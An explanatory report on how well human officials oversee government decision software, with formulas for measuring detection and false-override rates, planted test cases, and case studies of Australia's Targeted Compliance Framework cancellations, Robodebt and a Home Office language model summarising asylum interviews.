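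The miscalculated scores in Allegheny County show why staff need a separate warning when data is missing. A zero in the data could mean that a family had no history with the county or that a database query had failed. If the screen had distinguished the two, staff could have seen which scores to distrust, though De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test such a display.

When the program in the flight simulator gave no prompt, students missed many events that they would probably have caught without the program. Officials who get used to warnings may likewise treat a screen without one as proof that the data is sound. But if an agency puts warnings on everything, its staff will learn to click past them. Agencies also have to pay someone to work out which inputs are unreliable, which is probably most of the cost of using warnings.

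It is harder to show that facts are missing when a language model has left them out of a summary. Since April 2026 the Home Office has used one to summarise asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of the 203 summaries the Home Office checked (about 22%) failed. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so outsiders can't tell whether a typical failure was a wrong date or a missing account of torture. In either case, an official who reads only the summary has no sign of the error.

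The applicant would often notice an error immediately. Asylum seekers may correct the record of their interview, but as Illingworth points out, they never see the summary. Showing it to them would add translation costs and delay some decisions, but applicants are the only readers who know the facts, and they have every reason to check them. In Halina's case, a letter saying "we have recorded that you need help on one day a week" would be enough.

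### Reasons, training and time

An agency can treat accepting and rejecting alike by requiring a reason for both. Daniel would have to type the fact that supports his decision, such as "form says 4 days", whether he accepted or rejected the program's result. At 20 seconds a file, this would take 20 minutes of his day. Dropping the requirement for rejections instead would save time but leave the agency with no record of the program's faults.

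The software should ask for a fact rather than a general justification, or staff will paste the same sentence into every file. Even then, Daniel could copy the 1 from his screen without opening the form. The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Both IPIC and the Polish system asked for reasons only when officials disagreed. Polish clerks seldom disagreed, but they were also short of time and afraid of their supervisors, so it is unclear how much the form alone contributed. The change costs so little, however, that an agency could try it in one office and compare the results with another's.

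Training is more popular with agencies but has less evidence to support it. The doctors in Pakistan did worse with faulty advice despite their course on AI, and the students in the flight simulator followed wrong instructions despite a warning. General warnings do not seem to help much when someone is deciding a particular case.

Training on a known fault is more promising because it tells the official where to look. The agency can tell Daniel in a one-line email to check every applicant who needs help on exactly four days. But an agency that knows about a fault should repair it, so the training is useful only for the days or months until the repair. It also can't cover faults that nobody has found.

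Protected time keeps an official who stops to investigate from falling behind. Suppose Daniel rejects three recommendations a day, and each rejection takes ten minutes longer than an acceptance. The agency could lower his daily target from 60 files to about 56 to cover those 30 minutes. An office of 20 such officials would then need between one and two extra people to finish the same work. A bonus for each override would be a mistake, because Daniel could earn it by rejecting sound recommendations.

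AlgorithmWatch blamed a lack of time for much of the deference in Poland, but extra time doesn't help an official who can't open the form, and some officials will spend it on other work. An agency that can afford only one improvement for cases like Halina's should probably put the form on the screen, which also saves time.

### A second reader and a different kind of blame

Even with these changes, Daniel is more likely to get into trouble for wrongly rejecting the program's result than for wrongly accepting it. A second reader could make wrongly accepting it risky too. Each week a colleague would take a random sample of his files, including the ones he accepted, and decide them again from the original forms, without seeing the program's result or his. If the colleague found the 4 on Halina's form, the agency would correct her level and ask Daniel why he had missed it.

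Rereading one in 20 of Daniel's files would take little staff time. It means three files a day, or 21 minutes at his normal pace, so one full-time reader could cover 20 officials. The agency would have to treat honest mistakes leniently, or staff would become afraid both to accept the program's decisions and to override them.

Checking a small sample of a tool's output can reveal problems, but it leaves most of the errors uncorrected. The Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the interview summaries produced between April and July 2026. They found enough errors to show that the tool was performing worse than in its pilot. But for nearly every applicant whose summary was wrong, the official deciding the claim was the only person who could have noticed.

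The manager's approval is a lesser concern, because screeners in Allegheny County rejected many of the mistaken "mandatory" labels even though they needed a supervisor's agreement. Where approval causes delay, the manager could instead review a sample of changes afterwards. An agency might let Daniel make increases himself but keep prior approval for reductions, because a mistaken reduction can leave someone short of money before anyone notices it.

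### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green would probably consider many of these remedies a distraction. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee governments' computer programs. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement. Others stress that officials may depart from a program's output, or require their involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them assume people can do this job, and that policymakers have not examined that assumption.

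Evidence suggests that officials may not be able to correct a program's errors reliably. A rule against fully automated decisions achieves little if an official can satisfy it by approving whatever the program produces. Telling officials that they have discretion doesn't ensure that they use it well, because people follow wrong outputs and reject right ones, sometimes in ways that increase discrimination. Requirements for meaningful human involvement usually depend on training and explanations, but neither reliably enables people to tell good outputs from bad ones.

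Green also argues that these policies make flawed programs easier to adopt. A government that would hesitate to let a program decide who gets a disability allowance may be comfortable letting it advise Daniel. If the program fails, its supplier can say that it only gave advice, and the agency can say that an official made the decision. Daniel takes the blame, though he chose neither the program nor his target of 60 files. This is Elish's moral crumple zone, but Green adds that the promise of oversight may be why the agency bought the program.

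Official statements give this argument some support. When asked about IPIC, the Home Office stressed that staff make the final decision. Australia's aged care department assured the public that officials could override incorrect results, but told assessors to accept the tool's level. Both statements may be accurate, but they offer reassurance without evidence of how often anyone corrects the program.

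Green proposes moving the main burden from the individual official to the institution. Before adopting a program, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public could then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not go ahead without approval.

Halina's agency would have to explain why it needed a program to compare a number of days with four. If it proposed Daniel as the safeguard, it would have to test whether officials like him notice wrong levels. Somebody might well find the words "more than four" while preparing that test, before the program had underpaid anyone.

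The proposal puts the duty on the people who choose the program and set the targets, which is much better than telling Daniel to be more careful. But the evidence from a trial can go out of date. Officials in the trial may have half an hour for each file and know that someone is watching. If the agency later sets a target of 60 files a day, the approval would rest on working conditions that no longer exist. An approval should therefore specify the conditions, including the time for each file and access to the original forms, and lapse if the agency changes them. Public review could also become a formality for programs that few people hear about.

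### Errors that an official has already found

Under Green's proposal, an agency could let officials keep the power to override a program as long as it had evidence that their oversight worked. An agency without such evidence would have to decide what to do until it had some. A government could misuse Green's evidence that people oversee programs badly to argue that officials should not have this power.

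The strongest reply concerns errors that someone has already noticed. Much of the research on automation bias examines whether people detect a wrong output. Once Daniel has the form in his hand and can see the 4, he has detected the error, and taking away his power would only keep Halina on $150. She could still appeal, but she would have to suspect a mistake that Daniel already knows about. An Australian assessor who believes a widow needs level 5 is in a similar position, although the mistake, if it is one, is a matter of clinical judgement and harder to prove.

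The Allegheny study, which Green himself cites, supports this reply. Staff there avoided many of the program's mistakes, and without the power to override it they would have had to investigate every family it wrongly labelled. But the reply assumes that officials are usually right when they override. In the American bail system where most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, removing that power would have improved most judges' decisions, at least by the bail study's measures.

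Those judges were predicting behaviour, whereas Daniel is checking a fact that another official can confirm in seconds. An agency that distrusts its officials' hunches could still let them override the program whenever a record on file contradicts its data, and require a second opinion for any other override.

Green's evidence is most persuasive on whether to adopt the program. When an agency estimates how much harm a program might do, it should assume that officials will miss most of the errors unless it has shown otherwise. It can make that assumption and still give Daniel the power to correct the errors he finds. If the program would be too dangerous to use without him, the agency needs to know before it starts using the program how many of the errors he catches.

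## Testing whether an override reduces errors

To measure how well an official's overrides protect people from a program's errors, an agency has to count the official's mistakes as well as the corrections. If the program wrongly sets one person's payment at $150 and the official raises it to the correct $230, there is one fewer error. If the official then raises another person's payment when $150 was correct, the number of errors returns to what it was before either override.

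### How many errors remain

The number of errors left after officials have overridden some of a program's results is

N[e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f]

Here N is the number of decisions and e is the program's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong. The detection rate, h, is the share of wrong outputs that officials replace with the right decision. The false-override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that they replace with a wrong one. The program gets Ne decisions wrong, and officials fail to correct Ne(1 − h) of them. It gets N(1 − e) right, and officials replace N(1 − e)f of those with wrong decisions. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) does the same accounting by sorting decisions by whether the program was right and whether the human followed it.

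If nobody overrides anything, Ne errors remain. Overrides therefore reduce errors only if

f < eh/(1 − e)

which means that officials must correct more results than they spoil.

Three hypothetical offices each make 10,000 decisions using a program that is wrong 5% of the time. Without overrides, each office would have 500 errors.

| Invented office | h | f | Errors corrected | Correct results spoiled | Errors left | Override rate |
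| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | 5% | 0.2% | 25 | 19 | 494 | 0.44% |
| East | 30% | 1% | 150 | 95 | 445 | 2.45% |
| West | 60% | 5% | 300 | 475 | 675 | 7.75% |

West overrides the program most often and performs worst. Its staff catch twice as many of the program's errors as East's do, but they also change one correct result in 20. Because the program produces 19 correct results for every wrong one, that small share adds up to 475 new errors. West would break even if f, the share of correct results that staff change, were about 3.2%.

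Nobody could have worked this out from the override rates. East's 245 overrides would leave 255 errors if they were all right and 745 if they were all wrong. An override rate is enough to show that overrides increased errors only when it is more than twice the program's error rate. The program made 500 errors in each of these offices, so at most 500 overrides can be corrections, and an office that made more than 1,000 overrides would introduce more errors than it corrected.

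West's staff are not bad at recognising errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people use AI, separates a checker's ability to tell right from wrong from their readiness to object. It measures the ability as

d′ = Φ⁻¹(h) − Φ⁻¹(f)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. West scores 1.9, East 1.8 and North 1.2, so West's staff are slightly the best at telling the difference but change results on too little evidence. If they kept the same ability and became cautious enough to bring f down to 1%, this model predicts that they would still catch about 33% of errors. That would leave 428 errors, fewer than in any of the three offices. West's staff need to learn when to leave a result alone, while North's probably need help finding errors.

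Overriding also becomes harder to justify as the program improves. Suppose a repair cut the error rate to 1%, and East's staff still corrected 30% of wrong results (h) and wrongly changed 1% of right ones (f). In 10,000 cases, they would correct 30 results and wrongly change 99, raising the number of errors from 100 to 169. An agency should therefore repeat its tests after every major repair.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a result similar to West's. In it, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was wrong in 25% of cases. They overrode 30.5% of the advice, and more than two-thirds of those overrides were mistakes. They corrected about 39% of the AI's errors (h) but also overrode about 28% of its correct advice (f). To improve on the AI, they needed an f below 13%, so errors rose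 from 25% to about 36%. The participants were not professional valuers and could not look up the answer on a form, so officials checking facts should do better.

The experiment also shows why an agency that redesigns a screen should measure both rates. Some participants saw the overall advice along with separate assessments of the car's photographs and specifications, each with explanations. They made fewer errors than people who saw only the overall advice (33% against 38%), but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes (35% against 44%). They did better mainly because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right.

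### Reading real files again

An agency can estimate all three rates by extending the blind second reading of Daniel's files to a random sample from the whole office. Suppose the readers check 1,000 of East's files and make no mistakes. They would find about 50 results that the program got wrong, 15 of which officials had corrected, so h would be 30%. They would also find nine or ten correct results that officials had changed to incorrect ones.

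Readers make mistakes, and because most of the program's results are right, a few mistakes can distort the figures badly. If the readers were wrong about 2% of files, they would report about 68 program errors instead of 50, and h would appear to be 22%. A third person should therefore check any file on which the reader disagrees with the program or the official.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends a documented tie-breaker for disagreements between overseers. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also recommends sampling a set share of decisions, such as 10%, and including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. An agency that reviewed only refusals would miss overpayments. In *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, the British regulator, the ICO, asks organisations to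 document the sample size and the acceptable error rate. It is best to set both before the review starts, so that nobody can change the acceptable rate to fit the results.

### Planting known errors

A sample of 1,000 files gives only a rough estimate of h because it contains few wrong results. If officials correct 15 of 50 wrong results, the 95% confidence interval, which shows how far chance could have moved the estimate, runs from about 17% to 43%.

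Test cases can narrow the estimate of h, the share of errors that officials correct. The agency creates files for imaginary applicants, plants a known error in each and sends them through the officials' normal queue with payment blocked. If officials correct 60 of 200 test cases, the estimate of h is 30%. The standard error is the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200, or about 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 36%.

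The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes a similar system in airport security. Software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and then tells the screeners whether they caught them.

The queue must also include test files with correct results. Otherwise an official could get a perfect score by changing every result. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* suggests using true statements that look surprising. In Halina's agency, one such file might describe someone who is seriously ill but needs help on only three days a week, so $150 is correct.

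Testing officials in a training room would be easier than testing them during their ordinary work, but it would probably overstate how many errors they catch. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, under fictitious names. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of the same radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a test session, they missed an average of 12%.

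Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how rare cancer was in the ordinary work, where about 1% of the mammograms showed it, compared with half in the test session. The two settings differed in other ways, but one would expect radiologists to take more care over what seemed to be real patients. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers have found this tendency to miss rare things hard to reduce.

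An agency can keep errors nearly as rare as usual by spreading the test cases out. If it added 200 wrong and 200 correct test files to 10,000 real ones over a year, the share of wrong results would rise only from 5% to 6.7%. At Daniel's pace of 60 files a day, the extra files would take about seven working days. The software should identify each test file as soon as he has submitted his decision, so that he doesn't write to a fictitious applicant.

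Test cases can measure only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. If nobody suspected that the program was wrongly set to "more than four" days, the agency might never create a test file for someone who needs help on exactly four. Rereading real files could reveal that fault, so the agency needs both methods.

Test cases also measure f poorly when it is small. If officials wrongly overrode two of 200 correct test decisions, f could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%. East's overrides add as many errors as they remove when f is about 1.6%, so the test would not show whether they were helping.

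A better method is to reread all 245 of East's overrides, mixed with accepted files so that the readers cannot tell which are which. If 150 overrides were right and 95 were wrong, they produced a net reduction of 55 errors. The agency can calculate this without h, which it needs only to count the errors its staff missed.

### Unequal harms

The formula gives every error equal weight, but wrongly refusing Halina the higher level probably does more harm than overpaying someone else by the same $80. Suppose all the program's errors are wrongful refusals of the higher level, and every mistaken override is an overpayment. If the agency counts a refusal as w times as harmful as an overpayment, overrides reduce total harm when f is below w × eh/(1 − e).

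With w set at 3, the program alone would do 1,500 units of harm, North 1,444, East 1,145 and West 1,075. West now does the least harm, even though it makes the most errors, because most of its errors are the less harmful kind. It does better than East once a refusal counts for more than about two and a half overpayments.

Overrides instead increase harm if the program's errors are overpayments and officials' mistaken overrides take money from people who are entitled to it. The program alone would then do 500 units of harm, compared with 532 with overrides in North, 635 in East and 1,625 in West. All three offices would do less harm by leaving the program's results alone, unless their staff became much more careful about reducing payments.

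No test can establish what the weight w should be, because it is a judgement about how much different people's losses matter. Ministers or parliament should choose it before the results arrive, since an agency that chose it afterwards could pick whichever weight made its staff look best.

### Differences between groups

An office can reduce errors overall and still increase them for some applicants. Suppose that 2,000 of East's 10,000 applicants need an interpreter, and that the program is wrong for 5% of applicants in each group. For applicants who don't need an interpreter, officials correct 35% of the program's errors and wrongly change 0.5% of its correct results. For those who do, officials correct only 10% of the errors and wrongly change 3% of the correct results.

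These figures add up to East's overall results of 150 corrections and 95 spoiled decisions. But overrides reduce the error rate from 5% to 3.7% for applicants without an interpreter and raise it from 5% to about 7.4% for those with one. An agency that published only the total of 445 errors would not know that overrides were harming applicants with an interpreter.

The EDPS recommends designing samples to detect such differences. A simple random sample may include too few people from a small group. If only 40 of the 200 wrong test cases involved an interpreter and officials caught four, the interval for h would run from about 3% to 24%. The agency should include more of these cases, then weight the results by each group's real size when calculating the overall rate. It could also create pairs of test files that differ only in the applicant's name or language, to see whether officials treat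 the same error differently.

### Cases with no agreed answer

Counting errors requires a right answer to compare each decision with, but some decisions have no single right answer. The Commonwealth Ombudsman gives the example of a law under which a decision depends on whether someone is a "fit and proper person".

An independent panel of three people can help show what the right decision was in each case. Each member decides separately, from the full file and without seeing the program's result. Mishra and colleagues used three automotive experts, who did not see the AI's advice, to set the correct prices for the cars in their study.

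If all three members of the panel agree and the program gives a different answer, the agency can reasonably count an error. If the members split, it should treat both answers as acceptable. Suppose the panel agrees on 70 of 100 cases and the program gives a different answer in seven of those 70. The program's error rate is 10% for those 70 cases, and the agency can't calculate one for the other 30.

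Agreement does not prove that an answer is right. Three people choosing at random between two answers would all agree a quarter of the time, and colleagues who trained together may share a mistaken view of the law. Including someone from outside the agency, such as a disability specialist or a former tribunal member, makes shared mistakes less likely. A casting vote gives the applicant a decision, but the agency should not record the losing view as an error.

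The panel should also distinguish a bad result from an incorrect one. If Halina has seizures on two days a week, its members should record $150 as correct and then say whether they think the regulation gives her too little.

Predictions need a different test because a panel cannot know how a defendant who had to post money bail would have behaved without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, since the judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

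*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that dealt with this problem. The judge saw a program's bail recommendation in a randomly chosen set of cases, so the share of defendants who would have behaved well if released was about the same with and without the recommendation. Nobody knows that share, but it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

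The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. The judge rejected about a quarter of them and made fewer errors than the program alone would have in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. This is the opposite of the result in the American bail system where most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so an agency should not assume that another agency's results apply to its own staff. It could run a similar trial by hiding the program's recommendation from officials in randomly chosen cases.

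### The figures an agency should publish

Australia's Schedule 5 requires the aged care department to report the number of program actions that officials replaced. That number does not show whether the replacements were right. The EDPS checklist suggests measuring both the detection rate and the override frequency, but its examples do not include the false-override rate. West would look the most vigilant of the three offices on both measures. If managers rewarded staff for a high detection rate alone, other offices would have a reason to copy West.

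The ICO asks organisations to report test results to senior management and key stakeholders. The EDPS goes further, saying that institutions need to share the results of human oversight tests to be transparent. If an agency published its results, a parliamentary committee or an ombudsman could question it about them. The agency should give the sample size and 95% interval for each estimate, and say how long officials had for each file.

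| Figure to publish | What it can show | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total decisions and override rate | How often officials change the program's result | Whether the changes were right |
| Program's error rate, from blind rereading | How often the program gives a wrong result | Errors that the readers also make, or harm from a bad rule |
| Detection rate | What share of wrong results officials correct | Whether they would catch kinds of error that the tests left out |
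| False-override rate | How often officials spoil a correct result | Whether overriding helps overall, unless the agency also publishes the error and detection rates |
| Errors before and after overrides | Whether overriding reduces the number of errors | How much harm the remaining errors do |
| Errors by type and by group of applicants | Who gains and who loses from overrides | Reliable rates for groups with very few cases |
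| Share of discretionary cases on which panels split | How often careful people reach different answers | Which answer is better |

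## From correcting one case to repairing the program

An override corrects one person's result and leaves the program as it was. Suppose that 2,000 people on Halina's allowance need help on exactly four days a week, and that officials notice the error in 30% of their files. They raise the allowance to $230 for 600 people. The other 1,400 keep losing $80 a week each, a total of $112,000 a week, and the program gives the wrong level to the next applicant who needs help on four days. A programmer could change "more than four" to "four or more" in minutes, but that would not repay the money people had already lost.

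Few of the 1,400 are likely to complain. In two Australian welfare schemes, an error went on for years while officials and tribunals corrected individual cases.

### A penalty that became optional

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises unemployed Australians who do not complete the tasks required for their payments. Contractors called providers set most people's tasks, such as job applications and appointments, and record a demerit when someone misses one without a valid reason. After five demerits in six months, Services Australia, the agency that runs Centrelink, assesses whether the person can meet the requirements. If it finds that they can, they enter the "penalty zone", where the first failure costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. A third failure ends the payment, and the person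 must reapply and go four weeks without it.

Section 42AF(2)(d) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 covers that last penalty. It used to state that the secretary "must" cancel the payment if someone had persistently failed to meet their obligations and had no reasonable excuse. On 8 April 2022 parliament changed "must" to "may". The government explained that cancelling might have no practical effect or might not be appropriate, for instance when someone missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. An official who found no reasonable excuse now had to consider whether cancelling was appropriate.

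Nobody changed the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that a Services Australia official decided whether the person had an excuse and recorded the failure. The system then cancelled the payment immediately, without the official considering whether it should be cancelled. The Ombudsman concluded that these cancellations were unlawful.

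Between April 2022 and July 2024, the officials investigated 18,170 failures that providers had recorded against people in the penalty zone, and rejected 27% of them after talking to the person, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). But they were answering the question about excuses, and the process gave them no point at which to answer the new question, even though the law required it.

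The system made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the providers' services. DEWR had recorded a difficulty such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy for 24% of those affected.

### Why the error lasted more than two years

DEWR meant the amendment to reflect its existing practice, so it did not expect anything to change. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew that the computer cancelled payments automatically. The lawyers, who had not designed the new wording to support automation, assumed the policy staff understood it. Services Australia came close to finding the problem in April 2021, when it asked what removing "must" would do and called a meeting on the bill "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR wrote that the bill would support existing processes,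 and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

Testing did not reveal the mistake either. DEWR checked that the software followed the business rules, the instructions staff had written for the programmers. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could not establish that anyone checked the software against the Act. A program that leaves out a legal requirement will pass a check against the business rules if they leave it out too. Services Australia's quality checkers looked for decisions that the law did not support, but they believed these decisions were lawful.

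Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations on 4 July. The system had been making about 37 unlawful cancellations a month. If that pace was steady, around 350 came after the lawyers' warning, and more than 100 after the draft advice. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September, but found that by March DEWR knew enough to act. It also found that DEWR had passed the risk to job seekers.

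DEWR did not brief the Ombudsman until November 2024, and its secretary publicly explained the problem to a Senate committee in February 2025. That month, a Services Australia letter still warned someone that their next failure could end their payment.

The framework had other faults. In April 2020 DEWR's computing staff found that the system was keeping some people in the penalty zone too long. This error and a similar one affected 1,165 people before DEWR released repairs in August and September 2023. The repairs caused a new error that could stop an official's override from taking full effect. When someone removed a demerit from a person's record, the system did not always release the person from the penalty zone, and it wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people.

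The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the whole system in 2025. It could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions, and it found that the system's logic did not match the law's intent.

### Compensation for people who never complained

DEWR reviewed all 985 cancellations. It decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion lawfully, because the government's scheme for defective administration compensates actual loss. It recommended compensation for 603 people based on its own records, though it later found that one of them had lost nothing. It invited another 361 people to send more information, and 54 did. DEWR then recommended payment for 37 of the 54, and for another 11 people after rechecking its records. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of $872,963.80.

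DEWR wrote to the 361 people about money they might be owed, but only 15% replied. Some may have known that they had lost nothing, for example because they had found a job. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the letters because the first one did not explain the cancellation or say when it happened, and some people would have had to remember events from three years earlier. The Ombudsman found this approach was not fair or reasonable because it put the burden of proof on people who had suffered from the agencies' mistake.

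DEWR had some reason to judge each loss separately, because public money should not compensate someone who lost nothing. But no official considered the question in 2022, and nobody can now establish what one would have decided. A better rule would have been to pay everyone the four weeks' income unless DEWR's own records showed that they had not lost it. DEWR recommended an average of about $1,440 per person, so paying the remaining 313 people at that rate would have cost about $450,000. In late 2025 the government announced $44 million to fix the framework, mostly for human decision-makers, according to The Point (2026).

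The 964 people are also only a small part of those who may have lost money. The Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare organisation, said that 10,000 or more people may have faced unlawful penalties or cancellations (ACOSS, 2025). A much larger group had payments cancelled under section 42AM for not getting back in touch with employment services within four weeks. The system counted the four weeks from the wrong notice and generally cancelled these payments about two days early. The Ombudsman's December report cites a Guardian analysis that put illegal cancellations at more than 300,000. The error may not have cost all of these people money, since some would not have made contact in the extra two days either.

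DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* invites claims over section 42AM cancellations from December 2020 to the end of 2025, and over some penalties for refusing or losing a job. The terms are easier than before, because a written statement is usually enough to claim the missing payments and people can claim for other losses at the same time. Since October 2026, DEWR has also used its records to find likely claimants and invite them to apply.

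But they still have to apply. DEWR promises in its *Principles of compensation* not to make people fill in an application that duplicates information it already holds. The simplest way to keep that promise would be to pay the missing income automatically where the records show a loss, and use the form only for losses that the claimant alone knows about, such as a late fee on a power bill.

### What the agencies have changed

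DEWR accepted all seven recommendations in the Ombudsman's August report, and Services Australia accepted the five that concerned it. They included continuously checking the system against the law and planning for large-scale remedies as well as case-by-case ones. DEWR also accepted the December recommendations that applied to it. Services Australia did not accept one December recommendation, that people in the penalty zone should ideally have five days to respond before the system suspended their payments. It said this was a policy question for DEWR.

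Meanwhile, providers issued 618,000 suspension notices between July and September 2025, up from 504,000 in the previous quarter, according to the Antipoverty Centre's *Vague and incoherent*. A suspension can end with back pay, but someone without savings may miss a rent payment before then.

Cancellations under section 42AM resumed on 26 October 2026, along with suspensions for refusing work. The Antipoverty Centre and other welfare groups objected in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that DEWR had not shown its processes would prevent unlawful decisions. They said more than 80,000 payments had ended under these rules in one year before the pause.

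Section 42AF(2) remains on hold. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Simon Duggan, DEWR's secretary, expected it to return in the first quarter of 2027. He said the government had committed to human involvement in key parts of the process and to proper use of discretion where the law requires it. How often officials rejected providers' findings suggests that talking to people before penalising them is worthwhile. But it will help officials use their discretion only if the new screens and guidance make them consider whether cancellation is appropriate as well as whether the person had an excuse.

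The 2022 Act also required the secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework covering natural justice, human rights, bias, privacy and accessibility, but it set no deadline, and this safeguard is still not in place. DEWR had a draft when the Robodebt royal commission reported in July 2023, but then delayed the framework to keep it consistent with the government's planned rules for all automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have made the framework and revised it later. DEWR consulted on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses in November.

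### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made a simpler mistake that produced far more wrong results. Australian unemployment payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office's records mostly showed what an employer had paid over a year or another long period. The government looked for undeclared income by dividing the tax figure evenly across the fortnights and comparing the result with what the person had reported to Centrelink.

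Suppose a worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims payments for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. His tax record shows $26,000 for the year. The program averages this over 26 fortnights to get $1,000 a fortnight, treats him as having hidden that amount in every fortnight he was unemployed, and calculates a debt he does not owe. Averaging is reliable only for people whose income hardly changes, and many people claim unemployment payments because their income has changed.

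Centrelink had long used tax records to find cases worth investigating. Before Robodebt, an official would normally look into the mismatch and could require an employer to provide payslips. Under Robodebt, officials largely stopped doing this, and Centrelink told people to explain the mismatch themselves, often online and about jobs they had left years earlier. If they did not reply, or could not find their payslips, the program used the average. The royal commission, as quoted by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, concluded that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did".

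The government later gave staff a larger role, but this was not enough to repair the program, because staff still used averages when payslips were missing. Like the officials who decided excuses under section 42AF, they were applying an unlawful process.

People could ask for a review, and many who could find their payslips got their debts reduced or cancelled. The agency could treat each reduction as the result of new information from the person rather than as evidence against averaging. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that an average alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal. It accepted the results for those applicants but kept sending debt notices to everyone else. The tribunal did not routinely publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same problem could not easily learn of them, whereas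 an appeal would have led to a published ruling.

Correcting a single case can even protect a faulty program from a court ruling. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The agency recalculated the debt as zero, which removed most of the reason for a judge to rule on averaging. The court reached that question only in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop relying on averages alone, and days later it conceded that Amato's debt was invalid. Social services lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might not be consistent with the law.

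A Federal Court judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2020 the government announced refunds of $721 million on about 470,000 debts, and most people did not have to apply. The refunds returned what people had paid but did not compensate them for distress or other losses. People sought that compensation through a class action, which led to a settlement of $112 million and, in 2025, an agreement to pay another $475 million.

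### Two recommendations on automated decisions

The royal commission, led by Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations, two of which concerned automated decisions in general. In Recommendation 17.1, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation. The framework would give people a clear path to review, require departments to explain in plain language on their websites how they used automation, and allow independent experts to examine the business rules and algorithms. In Recommendation 17.2, the commission asked the government to consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use.

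The government accepted both recommendations in November 2023, but three years later it has created neither the framework nor the monitoring body. Meanwhile, not all agencies were following the commission's advice voluntarily. The Ombudsman found that the aged care department had not complied with two of the commission's recommendations.

The recommendations would have exposed averaging to outside scrutiny, because an expert who read the business rules could have worked through an example like Marcus's. But neither recommendation specifies who must stop a program when an expert finds an error, or who must repay the people it has harmed.

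### From a log of overrides to a repair

An agency should therefore settle these steps before it starts using a program. It can begin by recording the reason for every override, including the fact that showed the result was wrong. "New information" is too vague a reason. It was the main one Services Australia recorded when it found people incapable of meeting their requirements, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman noted that people may not know whether a provider has written down what they said. In its log, the agency should separate facts nobody knew from facts that it or its contractor had failed to record or ask for.

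Someone must then look for clusters of overrides. Suppose officials normally override 0.5% of an agency's results, and 400 files in one month concern people who need help on exactly four days. The agency would expect two overrides among them. If overrides were independent, the chance of eight or more would be about one in 900. An agency that checked 100 such groups every month and investigated any with eight or more overrides would get a false alarm about once every nine months. Those few unnecessary investigations would be worth accepting to find the fault in Halina's case.

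DEWR and Services Australia had many corrections to study. Besides the 27% of failures that officials rejected, DEWR removed almost one in five of the failures it reviewed. Most of these corrected decisions made by providers rather than by a program, but studying them in the same way would show which providers and which kinds of task caused problems. The Ombudsman could not tell how DEWR used the figures, and DEWR could not say how complaints about providers had ended between July 2022 and July 2024.

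However, a log of overrides would not have revealed the section 42AF error, because officials did not know they had a discretion and so could not record that the system had ignored it. The agency must also collect complaints, tribunal rulings and lawyers' doubts in one place, and give a named official the duty to act on them. Under Robodebt, Carney's rulings would have been reason enough to investigate.

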